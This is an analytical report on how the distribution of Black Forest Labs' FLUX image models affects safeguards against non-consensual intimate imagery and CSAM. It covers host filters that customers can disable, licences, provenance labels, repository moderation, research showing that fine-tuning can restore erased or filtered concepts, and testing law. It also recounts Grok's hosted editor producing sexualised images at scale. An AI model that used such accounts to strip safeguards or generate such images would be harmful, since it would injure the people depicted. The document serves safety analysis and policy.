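Black Forest Labs leaves much of the distribution of its models to other companies, so the filters on its own servers may be missing or switched off where people use the models. When the company opened the Kontext beta, it had already named fal, Replicate, Runware, DataCrunch, Together AI and Hugging Face as distributors of the public version.

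The first five are hosting partners, which run a model on their own servers and charge customers to use it. Hugging Face and Civitai are mainly model repositories, sites where people download model files. Other groups make software, such as ComfyUI, for running those files at home.

Some companies fill more than one role. Hugging Face also runs demonstrations of models on its site. Civitai trains adapters for its users, and Kamachee and colleagues cite the company's own count of 446,000 adapters trained in 2024. ComfyOrg, the company behind ComfyUI, was a partner for the closed Kontext models [pro] and [max]. A ComfyUI user may therefore run one model on their own graphics card and send requests for another to a company's servers.

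### Following a request

Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks an image editor to change the colleague's clothes. The request may be innocent, or it may be an attempt to make NCII. If it goes through a host, the host has several chances to intervene:

1. The request arrives with a key that identifies the customer's account.
2. The host can check the prompt and the photograph, and refuse before the model runs.
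3. The model makes the picture.
4. The host can check the picture and withhold it.
5. The host can keep a record, look for patterns across many requests and close the account.

fal's documentation for Kontext [dev] covers some of these steps. The response to each request includes a flag for every picture that shows whether it contains sexual or similar content. The output also appears in the customer's request history, unless the customer chooses to receive the picture directly in the response.

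The customer is often another company, such as the maker of a photo app, so the host may know which app sent a request but not which person typed it. For Black Forest Labs' own service, its *FLUX API Service Terms* requires customers to screen what their users submit and to impose rules at least as strict as those of Black Forest Labs. The same terms let Black Forest Labs use prompts, uploads and outputs to improve its models. The company could therefore train a later model against misuse it sees on its servers, but people's photographs may also be used in that training.

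If the person downloads the model instead, the repository's role ends before they make the request. For FLUX.2 [dev], Hugging Face has the person's contact details from the sign-in page, but it never receives the colleague's photograph. The makers of ComfyUI don't receive it either if the model runs on the user's own computer. Clubic's *Pas besoin d’un PC de luxe*, a French article on FLUX 3 Image Klein, presents this as an advantage, since reference pictures can stay on the PC. This benefits a photographer with confidential client pictures, but it also means nobody else can check what the model is doing.

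| Distributor | What it can see | What it can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Account, prompt, uploads, output | A single request, or the whole account |
| Repository | Account, model file and description, number of downloads | An upload or a download of a model |
| Maker of local software | Normally nothing about a request that runs locally | Features it chooses not to build |

### Filters that customers can switch off

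Most of the hosts that Black Forest Labs named turn a filter on by default and let customers turn it off. For Kontext [dev], fal and DataCrunch (which documents the service under the name Verda) check images unless the request disables the check. According to Replicate's *Safety checking*, its filter is always on for FLUX and fine-tuned versions of it on the Replicate website, but API customers can disable it.

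Together AI rejects flagged requests with an error message, but customers can disable its checker too. The checker also doesn't run on two FLUX models, Schnell Free and Pro. Runware's *Is there a way to filter out NSFW content?* explains how customers can enable filtering, which suggests it may be off by default.

| Service | Default | Can the customer change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Black Forest Labs' own API | On | Not for CSAM and NCII, but yes for some other content, such as gore |
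| fal, Kontext [dev] | On | Yes |
| DataCrunch, Kontext [dev] | On | Yes |
| Replicate, FLUX and its fine-tuned versions | On | Yes, through the API |
| Together AI | On for most models | Yes |
| Runware | Customer enables it | Yes |

Replicate lets customers turn the checker off because it sometimes flags harmless pictures. False alarms can be a serious problem even with a fairly accurate filter, because most requests are innocent. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 requests are abusive, and that the filter catches 95% of those but also flags 2% of the innocent ones (all invented figures). It would block 95 abusive requests and 1,998 innocent ones, so more than 95% of the blocked requests would be harmless. A swimwear shop would probably see an even higher share of false alarms. Replicate suggests that customers who turn off its checker can use a different one.

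But a customer who wants to make prohibited images can also turn the filter off. The default mainly protects people who use the host's website, or an app whose developer has left the filter on. A host may also run checks that its public documents don't mention, and it has a payment record for each customer. The safety training in the model's weights also works when the filter is off.

Black Forest Labs is stricter on its own API, where customers cannot change the CSAM and NCII filters. Other hosts could do the same while letting customers relax the rules on gore or on nudity in general. For one closed FLUX model, fal already offers a tolerance scale from 1 to 6, with a default of 2, instead of an on/off switch.

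A fixed filter for NCII is harder to build than one for nudity. A program can often detect nudity in a picture, but it can't determine from the picture alone whether the person exists or consented. A host that sees the upload has more evidence because it can compare the uploaded photograph with the generated picture. Runware's *Content Safety* describes a checker that customers could run on uploads, before generation or across an existing library, though it only classifies pictures and videos as safe or not safe for work.

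The later tests in which ordinary moderation caught nearly all of FLUX.2's remaining vulnerabilities are therefore a best case. They suggest what a host can achieve with the filters on, but they didn't measure how many customers keep them on.

### Grok's image editing

Filters also work only if the operator chooses to use them. Grok, xAI's AI system, is the clearest recent example of a hosted image editor without adequate safeguards. The editor's weights were not public, so every request passed through servers where the operator could have refused it.

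Kamachee and colleagues report a peak of 7,751 sexualised images an hour, or more than two a second. That was the busiest hour, so multiplying it by 24 would exaggerate the daily total. The figure also covers a wider range of images than NCII. But even if only a tenth were NCII (an invented share), that single hour would have produced about 775 NCII images.

In January 2026 X, the social network where Grok was posting the pictures, limited image editing there to paying subscribers. Mid-month, it then announced that it had blocked Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. The misuse had begun in late December, so the company had let it continue for at least two weeks.

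OpenAI hosted DALL-E 2 too, with no known misuse of this kind at scale. Both companies had the technical means to control their models, but they used those means differently. A developer that counts on hosting as the safer stage of a release therefore has to check how each host will run the model.

### Duties in the licences

Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1*, which covers FLUX.2 [dev] and the 9B [klein] models, passes some of the work of preventing misuse to whoever downloads them. Users must either apply filters or review pictures manually. Those who choose review must check for unlawful and infringing content before they distribute a picture. All users must also disclose that a picture is AI-generated where the law requires it. The restrictions apply to fine-tuned versions as well as the original models.

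The review option applies only when someone shows or passes on a picture, so a person who keeps every picture private can meet this condition without filtering or reviewing anything. The licence separately forbids making CSAM and NCII, even in private, but Black Forest Labs is unlikely to find out when someone does.

Breaking the terms ends the licence automatically. Black Forest Labs can also end it at any time by giving notice, and the holder must then stop using and sharing the model. To enforce this, the company has to know who has a copy. The sign-in page on Hugging Face helps only partly, because the licence lets people redistribute the model for non-commercial purposes if they include the licence and a notice. Someone who gets the files from another user may never have given Black Forest Labs any contact details.

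The company relies mainly on its right to make random checks on known deployers of Kontext [dev] and FLUX.2 [dev] to monitor compliance. A business that advertises an app built on FLUX is easy to find. The model cards don't report results from such checks or say what happens to a deployer that fails one, and the card for [klein] doesn't mention them.

Businesses that pay to run the models themselves accept more control from Black Forest Labs. Its *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms*, revised in August 2026, offer the same choice between filters and review, but the company can also require customers to use reasonable filters and labelling tools that it provides or endorses. It can also tell a customer to delete a model. If someone found a serious fault after release, the company could use this clause to recall the weights from its paying customers in the EU, although it would depend on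 them to comply.

These standard terms do not allow a business to offer the model to others through an API. A company must arrange that with the sales team, so the published terms don't show what Black Forest Labs requires of hosts like fal and Replicate. It could require a permanent NCII filter in those agreements. The filter switches in the hosts' documents suggest that it has not done so for the open models, unless the hosts run a second filter that they don't describe.

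The 4B versions of [klein] carry no duty to filter or review, and the company's pages are inconsistent about what other rules apply to them. Black Forest Labs' *Can I use the API for a commercial application?*, a help page from June 2026, lists the 4B model as "fully open, no restrictions". Black Forest Labs' *Usage Policy*, revised in August, states that it covers anyone who uses any FLUX model, including modified ones. But according to the 4B model card, users must accept the company's conditions before downloading only if they want the 9B models, so it is doubtful that the policy binds someone who has merely downloaded the 4B model.

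The newest open image model, FLUX 3 Image Klein, has a different licence, the FLUX Kommunity License, and the duties for FLUX.2 do not automatically apply to it. Black Forest Labs sells commercial licences to businesses that want to host the model themselves.

If Black Forest Labs finds a website or business misusing its models, it can send a takedown request. The company wrote in February 2026 that it monitors its hosted services and the wider developer community for misuse, and that it escalates takedown requests where necessary. It did not say how many requests it had sent or how many had succeeded.

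### Labels that show where a picture came from

A host can also label the pictures it makes. Black Forest Labs' API attaches a signed record to each picture, following a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). In outline, the server computes a hash of the picture, which is a short code that changes if the picture does. It puts the hash and the name of the generator into a record, $m$, and signs the record with a private key, $k$:

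$$s = \mathrm{Sign}_k(m).$$

The viewer's software recomputes the hash and checks the signature, $s$, with the matching public key. If someone has changed the picture or the record, the check fails. Without the private key, nobody can produce a valid signature for a different picture.

This works well on a server because every picture passes through it on the way to the customer, and the key never leaves it. On a home computer, the user can remove the step that adds the record. Black Forest Labs also can't put its private key in a public download, because anyone could extract it and sign a real photograph as a FLUX picture. For local use, the company therefore provides links to the standard and sample code for a pixel watermark. Its usage policy forbids removing either kind of label, but someone running the model at home may never add one.

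Even a provenance record added by a host is easy to lose, because a screenshot copies the picture without it. A missing record is therefore not evidence that a picture is real. Other hosts may not add a record at all. fal's description of its Kontext service's output lists the picture, the content flag and several technical details but no provenance record, although the image file could contain one.

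Labels are most useful against deception, for instance when a newsroom wants to check a picture of a flood. They do much less against NCII, because a fake intimate picture can humiliate the person in it even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake. A surviving record could still help an investigator work out which service made the picture.

### Computing power, revenue and software

The main reason to have hosting partners is computing capacity, not safety. Many people and companies lack a graphics card that can run a large model, or need far more pictures than one card can make. Hosts such as Cloudflare rent out that capacity.

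Partners also bring in revenue and customers. Krea and OpenArt, two services that offered Kontext to their users, helped Black Forest Labs collect data on which pictures people preferred. One of Black Forest Labs' newest closed models, FLUX 3 Max, is available only through fal, not through the company's own API.

Price can lead customers away from hosts and their filters. fal charges 2.5 cents per megapixel for Kontext [dev], so 100,000 one-megapixel pictures cost $2,500. Black Forest Labs' *Overview & Pricing*, from September 2025, lists a licence that lets businesses run the open models themselves for $999 a month, for up to 100,000 pictures. Before hardware costs, the licence is cheaper than fal above about 40,000 pictures a month. The businesses that generate the most pictures therefore have a good reason to run the model themselves. The licence still requires them to use filters or review,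 but no host supplies these.

Software makers matter most on release day, because few people can use a new model until their usual programs support it. Black Forest Labs listed ComfyUI, Hugging Face's Diffusers library and three other programs that worked with FLUX 3 Image Klein from the first day. Such early support makes the release more useful, but it also spreads the model quickly, so the developer has less time to respond if someone finds a fault in the first few days.

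Many hosting companies distribute models from several developers. The Decoder's list of partners for Ideogram 4.0 includes fal, Replicate, Runware, Hugging Face and ComfyUI, all of which also worked with Black Forest Labs. A host that improved its default filter could apply it to every image model it runs, including those whose developers did little safety work.

### Moderation at Civitai and Hugging Face

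Repositories cannot see what people do with a model after downloading it, but they can affect how easy the model is to find. Kamachee and colleagues describe developers and repositories as critical bottlenecks in the supply of tools for making NCII, because there are far fewer of them than there are downstream apps and users. They argue that a repository adds to the harm if it does not actively look for and remove models designed for NCII.

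Checking new models takes a lot of work. Each comes with a name, a description and perhaps some sample pictures, but a moderator has to run it to be sure what it produces. Civitai reported 446,000 adapters for 2024, or about 1,200 a day. Han and colleagues found that some models on Hugging Face look harmless until someone tests them.

In May 2025, while under pressure from its payment processors, Civitai banned all models of real people. A complete ban is easier to enforce than a ban on sexual uses alone, because an adapter that reproduces someone's face need not contain anything sexual, and a moderator can't know what users will combine it with. But a complete ban also rules out harmless models, such as one that an actor has agreed to.

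The technology news site 404 Media reported in July 2025 that users had responded by uploading more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, which was slow to remove them. Hugging Face's content policy at the time prohibited sexual content made without the consent of the people shown, but it did not ban every model of a real person. Its moderators therefore had to decide what a model was for, while Civitai's moderators no longer did.

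The ban probably still reduced access. *Deepfakes on Demand* had counted almost 35,000 downloadable models of particular people, and 5,000 would be about a seventh of that. The comparison is rough because the two counts may cover different kinds of model, and users may have saved the most popular ones first. Kamachee and colleagues also found a separate website that archives material from Civitai to get around its moderation. People who already know about such sites have lost little, but a teenager searching Civitai for a model of a celebrity, or for a tool to use on a classmate, will find less than before.

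Fast removal matters because taking a model off a repository does nothing about the copies people have already downloaded. The models in the *Deepfakes on Demand* study averaged about 430 downloads each. If a site removes a model only after that many downloads, hundreds of people may already have a copy, and any of them can upload it again. A repository can make re-uploading harder by automatically blocking files identical to ones it has removed, but a small change to a file defeats an exact match.

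Cinder's tests did not measure the risk that people will fine-tune Black Forest Labs' models for misuse. Black Forest Labs relies partly on moderation at Hugging Face and Civitai, which it described as improving, to protect against harmful adapters. It did not report how quickly either site removes these adapters or how often they reappear.

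## What remains of the safeguards once anyone can download the weights?

Moderators can take a harmful adapter off a website, but they can't stop someone from training a new one. How much work training one takes depends on how well the safeguards in the weights resist further training.

### Separate filters

*GIFT* (Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues, 2025) describes safety checkers and licences as a first line of defence that isn't inherent to the model. A supplied filter still has some use after download. For example, a company building a drawing app for schools would want to block nudity, and a free filter saves it from having to make one. But people who want to make non-consensual intimate images will leave the filter out, so it does almost nothing to stop deliberate abuse.

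### Suppressed concepts can come back

Unlearning means training a finished model until it stops producing a chosen concept, such as nudity or a living artist's style. Black Forest Labs' safety fine-tuning of FLUX.2 has the same purpose, but the company hasn't published its method in detail, so tests of other methods are only a rough guide to how well FLUX.2's safeguards would hold up.

Many published methods for erasing concepts from a model leave much of the knowledge in place. In 2024, researchers at New York University's Tandon School of Engineering showed that models from which a concept had supposedly been erased could still reconstruct virtually any unsafe image that the original Stable Diffusion could make. They concluded that the methods worked much like input filters, blocking the usual inputs that produce a concept without removing the concept itself.

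*Unstable Unlearning* (2024) found that fine-tuning a model for harmless purposes could also unintentionally bring back erased concepts. In one example, the researchers removed cars from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then fine-tuned it, and a car appeared when they asked for a photo of an aeroplane. When they erased ten celebrities from the model, more fine-tuning brought back more of them, but even a very short run had some effect. If FLUX behaves the same way, a furniture shop that trains it on pictures of sofas could weaken the safeguards without noticing.

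### Making a model hard to retrain

Some researchers try to prepare a model before release so that harmful fine-tuning fails, which they call immunisation. GIFT, the method that Abdalla and colleagues developed, alternates between two tasks. In one, the model trains normally on harmless pictures so that it keeps its general ability. In the other, it trains on examples of the forbidden concept to minimise

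$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \varepsilon_\theta(x,c,t)-\varepsilon\rVert^2 + \beta \sum_j \mathrm{MSE}\big(z^{(j)}, \varepsilon^{(j)}\big).$$

The first term is the usual training error with its sign reversed. (Stable Diffusion predicts the noise, $\varepsilon$, itself.) Minimising this term makes the model worse at recovering a forbidden picture, $x$, from noise. In the second term, $z^{(j)}$ is the output of layer $j$ for such a picture, and $\varepsilon^{(j)}$ is random noise with the same mean and variance. Making the two more alike scrambles what the layer has learned about the concept. The number $\beta$ sets the balance between the terms.

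The second term is there because a model can lose the ability to draw something while its inner layers still represent it. Later training could then restore that ability quickly.

Abdalla and colleagues tested GIFT on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 26 objects, ten art styles and explicit content. For explicit content, they compared it with ESD, an unlearning method, and IMMA, an earlier immunisation method. The model treated with ESD soon relearned the explicit material. IMMA prevented this but also left the model poor at learning harmless subjects. The GIFT model produced noise or failed pictures when prompted for explicit content, and it could still learn harmless subjects.

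The often-quoted figure of 2,500 steps comes from this test, in which Abdalla and colleagues showed results after 500, 1,000 and 2,500 steps of hostile fine-tuning. It is the last point they showed, not the point where the protection broke. The test used only 40 explicit pictures, divided between the defence and the attack.

The results for art styles were more mixed. GIFT completely blocked Van Gogh's style for about 600 training steps. After that, the model began to reproduce the pictures it was being trained on, although it still couldn't apply the style to a new subject such as a cat. The same result would be a poor one for intimate imagery, where even a close copy of an existing picture can do harm.

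GIFT also handles only one concept at a time and needs representative examples of what it is meant to block. Abdalla and colleagues say that it does not guarantee full immunity and that more sophisticated techniques might bypass it.

### Tests of resistance in 2026

In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four immunisation methods, including IMMA but not GIFT. All four weakened substantially when the attack differed from the one the defender had prepared for. In many cases the protected model relearned the forbidden ability nearly as well as an unprotected one. The image-generation tests used artists' styles, so they don't directly measure resistance to sexual content. GIFT may be less vulnerable because it doesn't simulate a particular attack during immunisation, but nobody appears to have run the same tests on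 it.

Language models show a similar pattern. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) applied six defences to four open-weight models and extended the hostile training. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. However, one defence kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and some attacks succeeded only by making the model less capable.

Zloczower and colleagues trace the problem to the order in which the two sides act. The developer must choose its defence before release, while the attacker can examine the weights first and then decide how long to train. With a hosted model, the developer could respond to the attack.

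In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) write that no known method definitively prevents people from retraining open weights. They studied defences that slow training down, and developed one that takes less than 15 seconds to apply to a language model with 20 billion parameters. They also proved that an attacker who knows enough can undo a broad class of such defences, including theirs, with effort that grows only linearly with the size of the model. Their proof doesn't cover every possible defence, so a different kind could still work.

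In *Beyond User-Side Defenses*, Kang, Park and Ahn (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 so that it could not faithfully edit pictures their owners had treated with a protective tool. Without extra preparation, the model lost this protection after an attacker retrained it for a single pass through the attacker's pictures. A version prepared against longer attacks kept most of its protection after 20 passes. Making a model more resistant can also make it worse for other users.

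But that version also reproduced ordinary, unprotected pictures less accurately. Its fidelity score was 25.7 decibels, compared with 30.9 for the version without the extra preparation, which means its average squared error was about 3.3 times as large. A second run also kept noticeably less protection than the first. Kang and colleagues describe their result as "a delay on a single consumer GPU, not security".

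### Filtering the training data

Developers can avoid much of this problem by never teaching the model the concept. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) tests one version of this, removing all pictures of children from the training data. A model that can't draw children should not be able to combine them with adult sexual content.

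The first difficulty is finding the pictures. Creţu and colleagues tried more than 20 automated detection methods, and the best found 94% of the pictures of children. In a hypothetical dataset with 50 million pictures of children, that method would miss three million.

The researchers then trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. For legal and ethical reasons, they used a harmless stand-in for CSAM, a child wearing glasses, and human raters judged the results. Filtering made the stand-in harder to produce, but someone using the filtered model could still get it with high probability in at most 12 prompts. The children in these pictures looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models. After fine-tuning on pictures of children, the filtered model needed about as few prompts as the unfiltered one, and most of the age difference disappeared. Fine-tuning could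 restore the concept even when the filtering had been perfect.

Creţu and colleagues also propose a test of whether a safeguard is good enough. A model is secure against a particular attacker if

$$t_1 + t_2\,Q_\alpha \ge t_{\max}.$$

Here $t_1$ is the time needed to adapt the model, $t_2$ is the time needed to make and check one picture, and $Q_\alpha$ is the number of attempts needed to succeed with probability $\alpha$. The developer chooses $t_{\max}$, which could be as long as 20 years. Users of a hosted model normally can't adapt it, so the safeguard has to make $Q_\alpha$ very large. For an open model, $t_1$ has to be large too, ideally close to the time needed to train a model from scratch, but current safeguards fall far short of that.

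The filtering also affected harmless pictures. Koltermann (2026), in *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, reports that babies disappeared from pictures of mothers, as expected, but the women also looked noticeably older. Pictures of playgrounds also became harder to produce.

Creţu and colleagues conclude that current methods of filtering images of children out of training data give open-weight models no protection. This conclusion applies only indirectly to FLUX.2, because Black Forest Labs describes filtering out known CSAM and several kinds of adult material, not every picture of a child. Creţu and colleagues chose to filter children partly because "sexually explicit conduct" is harder to define. Still, they found that fine-tuning can restore a concept even after perfect filtering, which is a strong reason to expect that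 people could also teach a filtered model to draw nudity.

Kamachee and colleagues accept that point but still consider data filtering one of the more useful safeguards. Creţu and colleagues asked whether someone determined to defeat the filtering could do so. Kamachee and colleagues also asked how many people would try, and looked for an answer in what users had done with three generations of Stable Diffusion.

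### Three generations of Stable Diffusion

Kamachee and colleagues counted fine-tuned models on Civitai, including those the site tagged as adult content. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

| Generation | Adult material in the training data | Adult models | Ratio of adult to ordinary models | Ordinary models (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | Largely unfiltered | 37,075 | 0.49 | 75,700 |
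| Stable Diffusion 2.x | Filtered | 186 | 0.20 | 930 |
| SDXL | Not disclosed | 19,015 | 0.69 | 27,600 |

Version 1.x had about 200 times as many adult models as version 2.x, but it also had about 81 times as many ordinary models. Its ratio of adult to ordinary models, which partly allows for its greater popularity, was only about two and a half times as high. If version 2.x had attracted as many ordinary models as 1.x and kept its own ratio, it would have had about 15,000 adult models, 59% fewer than 1.x. That is a large difference, but much smaller than the difference in raw counts.

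However, correcting for popularity this way may remove some of the filter's real effect. Some people abandoned version 2.x because it couldn't produce explicit pictures, and they may have taken their ordinary projects elsewhere too. The filter may therefore have changed how people used the model more than the ratios suggest.

Searches for pictures gave an even more lopsided result. Three search terms for explicit content returned at least 179,345 results for version 1.x, at least 300,000 for SDXL and 128 for 2.x. Civitai shows at most 100,000 results per search, so the first two totals are probably too low.

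The versions differed in more than their filtering. Users complained that version 2.0 was poor at depicting celebrities and imitating artists' styles, as well as at producing explicit content. Kamachee and colleagues mention changes in the models' design and in the community's preferences as other possible explanations.

Adult content is also an imperfect proxy for NCII. Much of it shows invented people, cartoon characters or consenting adults. Some popular models specialise in drawn characters and are of little use for making a convincing picture of a real person. But a model that reproduces a real person's face may contain nothing sexual and carry no adult tag. Kamachee and colleagues used the proxy because searching for NCII would have been legally and ethically risky, and because people mostly make and share it in private.

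Users' rejection of version 2.x further limits what this case shows about filtering. In November 2022 they could keep using version 1.x, which was only a few months old. The low count for 2.x shows that few people used it for adult content, but many users may have made the same pictures with another model. Filtering is more likely to reduce the total amount of adult content if the unfiltered alternatives are clearly worse or hard to get.

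### LAION-5B and Stable Diffusion 1.5

In December 2023, David Thiel, then a researcher at Stanford, reported finding CSAM in LAION-5B, the dataset that supplied the training images for the first Stable Diffusion models. According to the dates Kamachee and colleagues give, LAION-5B had been public for 21 months by then, and Stable Diffusion for 16.

A cleaned version of the training dataset helps developers who train new models, but it can't change a model that someone has already trained. The weights contain no separate entry for each picture that a developer could delete. A developer can reliably remove a picture's influence only by retraining the model without it, and people who downloaded the old model can still keep it.

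Removing the abuse images before training would have been right, but it would not have made Stable Diffusion 1.x safe, because the training data would still have contained lawful pornography.

In the second case, Runway reportedly withdrew the model itself, removing its official Stable Diffusion 1.5 page from Hugging Face in August 2024. It is unclear whether child safety was the reason. Runway had published the model in October 2022, and by the time the page was removed, other people had copies of the weights.

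Researchers still had copies of version 1.5 after the withdrawal. Abdalla and colleagues used it for their GIFT experiments in 2025. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026), a study of how to stop adapters from reproducing their training pictures, also used it. These studies do not show how many copies remain, but they do show that the withdrawal did not end the model's use. At most, it would have inconvenienced people whose software downloaded the file from the official address, until they found another source.

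Old copies also limit what better safeguards can achieve. Kang and colleagues assumed that the attacker could not get an unprotected version of the part of the model they had modified. An attacker who had one could swap it in and remove the protection without any training. A developer can meet that condition only if it adds the protection before the first release and the unprotected version never leaks.

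### How much misuse is there?

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the charity that also helps Black Forest Labs filter its data, publishes the most regular figures. They cover child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and all have risen.

| What the figure counts | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of AI-generated CSAM, January to October | 199 in 2024 | 426 in 2025 |
| AI-generated videos | 13 in 2024 | 3,440 in 2025 |
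| AI-generated still images | Over 4,500 in all of 2025 | 6,310 in the first half of 2026 |
| Children's reports of intimate images of themselves that they believed were faked or altered | 397 in all of 2025 | 420 so far in 2026 |

The first row comes from the IWF (2025), the second from The Independent's *Criminals using AI to create ‘frightening’ number of child sexual abuse videos* (2026), and the last two from Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). If the second half of 2026 matches the first, the year's total for still images will be about 2.8 times that of 2025. The IWF identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, according to Henrys's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse material reached record high in 2025* (2026).

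Of these figures, the children's reports in the last row come closest to a count of NCII victims. They come from Report Remove, a service that helps keep intimate images of children offline. The reports record what the children believed, and a child who doesn't know about a fake picture can't report it.

These figures count only what people found or reported, so the true amount could be far higher. The totals can also rise because analysts search more or get better at recognising AI images. The rise in videos is probably too steep for that to explain all of it, though even a small increase from the starting figure of 13 would be a large percentage.

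None of these figures can be attributed to particular models. The published breakdowns cover details such as severity and the children's sex and age, but not the software used. An image usually has no reliable sign of which model made it, and its maker may have used a fine-tuned version or several tools in turn. Closed systems also contribute, as the misuse of Grok showed.

The evidence is better on which model families abusers prefer. Kamachee and colleagues, drawing on several earlier studies, name Stable Diffusion and FLUX as the main image models behind sexual deepfakes. Creţu and colleagues describe Stable Diffusion 1.x as popular for making CSAM. But neither paper gives the share of abusive images that came from each model, or separates FLUX.1 from the more heavily tested FLUX.2. The misuse figures therefore can't show whether Black Forest Labs' more careful releases reduced harm. The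 totals could have risen even if those releases helped, because people had other tools and the technology was improving.

### The case for friction

The research makes it plausible that built-in safeguards raise the expertise, data and computing power needed for misuse, as Black Forest Labs expects, but it doesn't support a claim that they will stop a capable person who keeps trying.

Making misuse harder can still reduce total harm. Kamachee and colleagues argue that safeguards deter casual misuse and make tools built for abuse less likely to become mainstream. And if people have to break a safeguard deliberately, lawmakers can more easily write rules aimed at those who do.

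Rosati and colleagues make a similar distinction between safety, which concerns accidental misuse, and security, which concerns motivated attackers. They say a method that slows retraining can be worthwhile for safety even though it fails as security. A teenager who wants a fake picture of a classmate falls somewhere between an accidental misuser and a motivated attacker.

What matters to such a person is the easiest route available. If $c$ is the effort or inconvenience they face, then

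$$c = \min(c_{\text{retrain}},\; c_{\text{find}},\; c_{\text{other}}),$$

where $c_{\text{retrain}}$ is the effort of retraining the new model, $c_{\text{find}}$ is the effort of finding a copy or adapter that someone else has already trained, and $c_{\text{other}}$ is the drawback of using a different model with weaker safeguards.

A method like GIFT directly increases only the difficulty of retraining the model. Even if retraining becomes ten times harder, people who would have downloaded a ready-made adapter are not hindered unless fewer skilled people make adapters to share.

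The third term changes over time. Stable Diffusion 1.5 will probably always be available to anyone who looks for it, but its pictures look worse in comparison with each new generation of models. Abusers who want convincing pictures therefore give up more quality by using the old model, which makes safeguards on the newest models more valuable. This holds only while other developers protect their models too. If one of them publishes an equally good model with weak safeguards, $c_{\text{other}}$ falls for everyone, and withdrawing that model later can't reliably raise it again.

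## What does the law allow or require before release?

In many countries, a company can break the law by testing whether its image model produces CSAM, because a test that exposes a fault in the safeguards does so by creating an illegal image.

The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), a Home Office paper written for Parliament, describes companies as either blocked from testing models for CSAM or facing "significant legal risk". Developers therefore can't tell when a safeguard fails or whether a repair has worked. The IWF was milder, calling testing difficult because testers might inadvertently create criminal images. The milder account fits what companies do, since Cinder's evaluation of FLUX.2 covered CSAM. But a small developer without specialist lawyers might reasonably decide not to test.

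Testing for NCII is easier to do lawfully than testing for CSAM. Since 6 February 2026, when *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* took effect, creating a fake intimate image of an adult without their consent has been an offence in England and Wales. Testers can therefore use photographs of consenting volunteers, or invented faces. Children cannot give such consent, so there is no equivalent for CSAM.

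### Authorised testers in the UK

On 12 November 2025 the UK government proposed an amendment to the bill that became the Crime and Policing Act 2026. The amendment would let ministers designate AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as authorised testers, according to the government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025). The bill already contained a power to authorise tests of tools suspected of being generators of child sexual abuse material. The amendment extended that power to ordinary models, and to tests for extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that authorised testers would be able to assess models before release.

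Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows the Secretary of State to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to certain offences. Testers could then check whether a tool was built to make prohibited material, or whether an ordinary release candidate could be used to make it. Under the Act's commencement rules, the power came into force on 29 June 2026, two months after the Act passed.

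The power gives developers in the UK no new defence until two steps are complete. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, and the Secretary of State must then authorise each tester. It is unclear whether either step has happened.

The government has described parts of the planned scheme, under which it can attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees to recover its costs, and suspend or withdraw permission. The regulations may also make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. In a Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), a minister promised "strict mandatory operational safeguards". The government also said it would bring together experts to help design protections against leaks and support for the researchers, who may have to look at disturbing images.

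How useful the scheme is to developers will depend on details the Act leaves to the regulations. To repair a model, a developer may want to keep the failed outputs and train against them. The defence covers activities "in connection with" testing, but the conditions could require testers to delete every image immediately. An authorisation would protect testers only against UK offences, so a German developer with American contractors would also need legal advice in Germany and the United States.

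The list of offences that can be covered by the defence may have a gap. It includes making or possessing a CSAM generator, and the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* mentions permission to possess one for testing. But it does not include the separate offence of making a tool for producing fake intimate images. A thorough test of an open-weight model would include retraining a copy to see how easily its safeguards can be removed. A tester who did that for NCII, and kept the copy secure, might have to rely on the ordinary defence of having taken all reasonable steps to prevent misuse. The Secretary of State can add offences to the list.

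### Should testing be compulsory?

Section 111 does not require a developer to test a model or delay its release. The children's charity NSPCC wanted testing to be mandatory, according to The Independent's *Law change set to allow AI testing* (2025). In a poll reported by Henrys, 78% of UK adults said that AI companies should be made to test for harms before release.

Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that a Member of Parliament also asked the government in January 2026 to assess the merits of mandatory testing. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, pointed to existing offences and the measures in the bill. He began his reply to a similar question in February with the same words.

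The best argument for compulsory testing is that careless developers will not join a voluntary scheme, and their models may need testing more. Those that apply will be careful companies willing to pay the fee and risk a fine if they break the conditions. But a duty to test would require someone to decide what counts as a pass, and no image developer has published a standard for this. The duty would also be hard to enforce against foreign or anonymous developers, whose weights people in the UK could still download. These difficulties are weaker reasons to exempt established companies that sell to UK customers.

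### Testing in the United States

US federal law also prohibits computer-generated images that look like photographs of real children being abused. As of 2025, the main statutes made no exception for safety testing. They do give a defence to someone who possesses fewer than three such images and promptly destroys or reports them. This defence is of little use for systematic testing because it doesn't cover producing the images, and a model that failed on one prompt in a thousand would produce about three in a test of 2,800 prompts.

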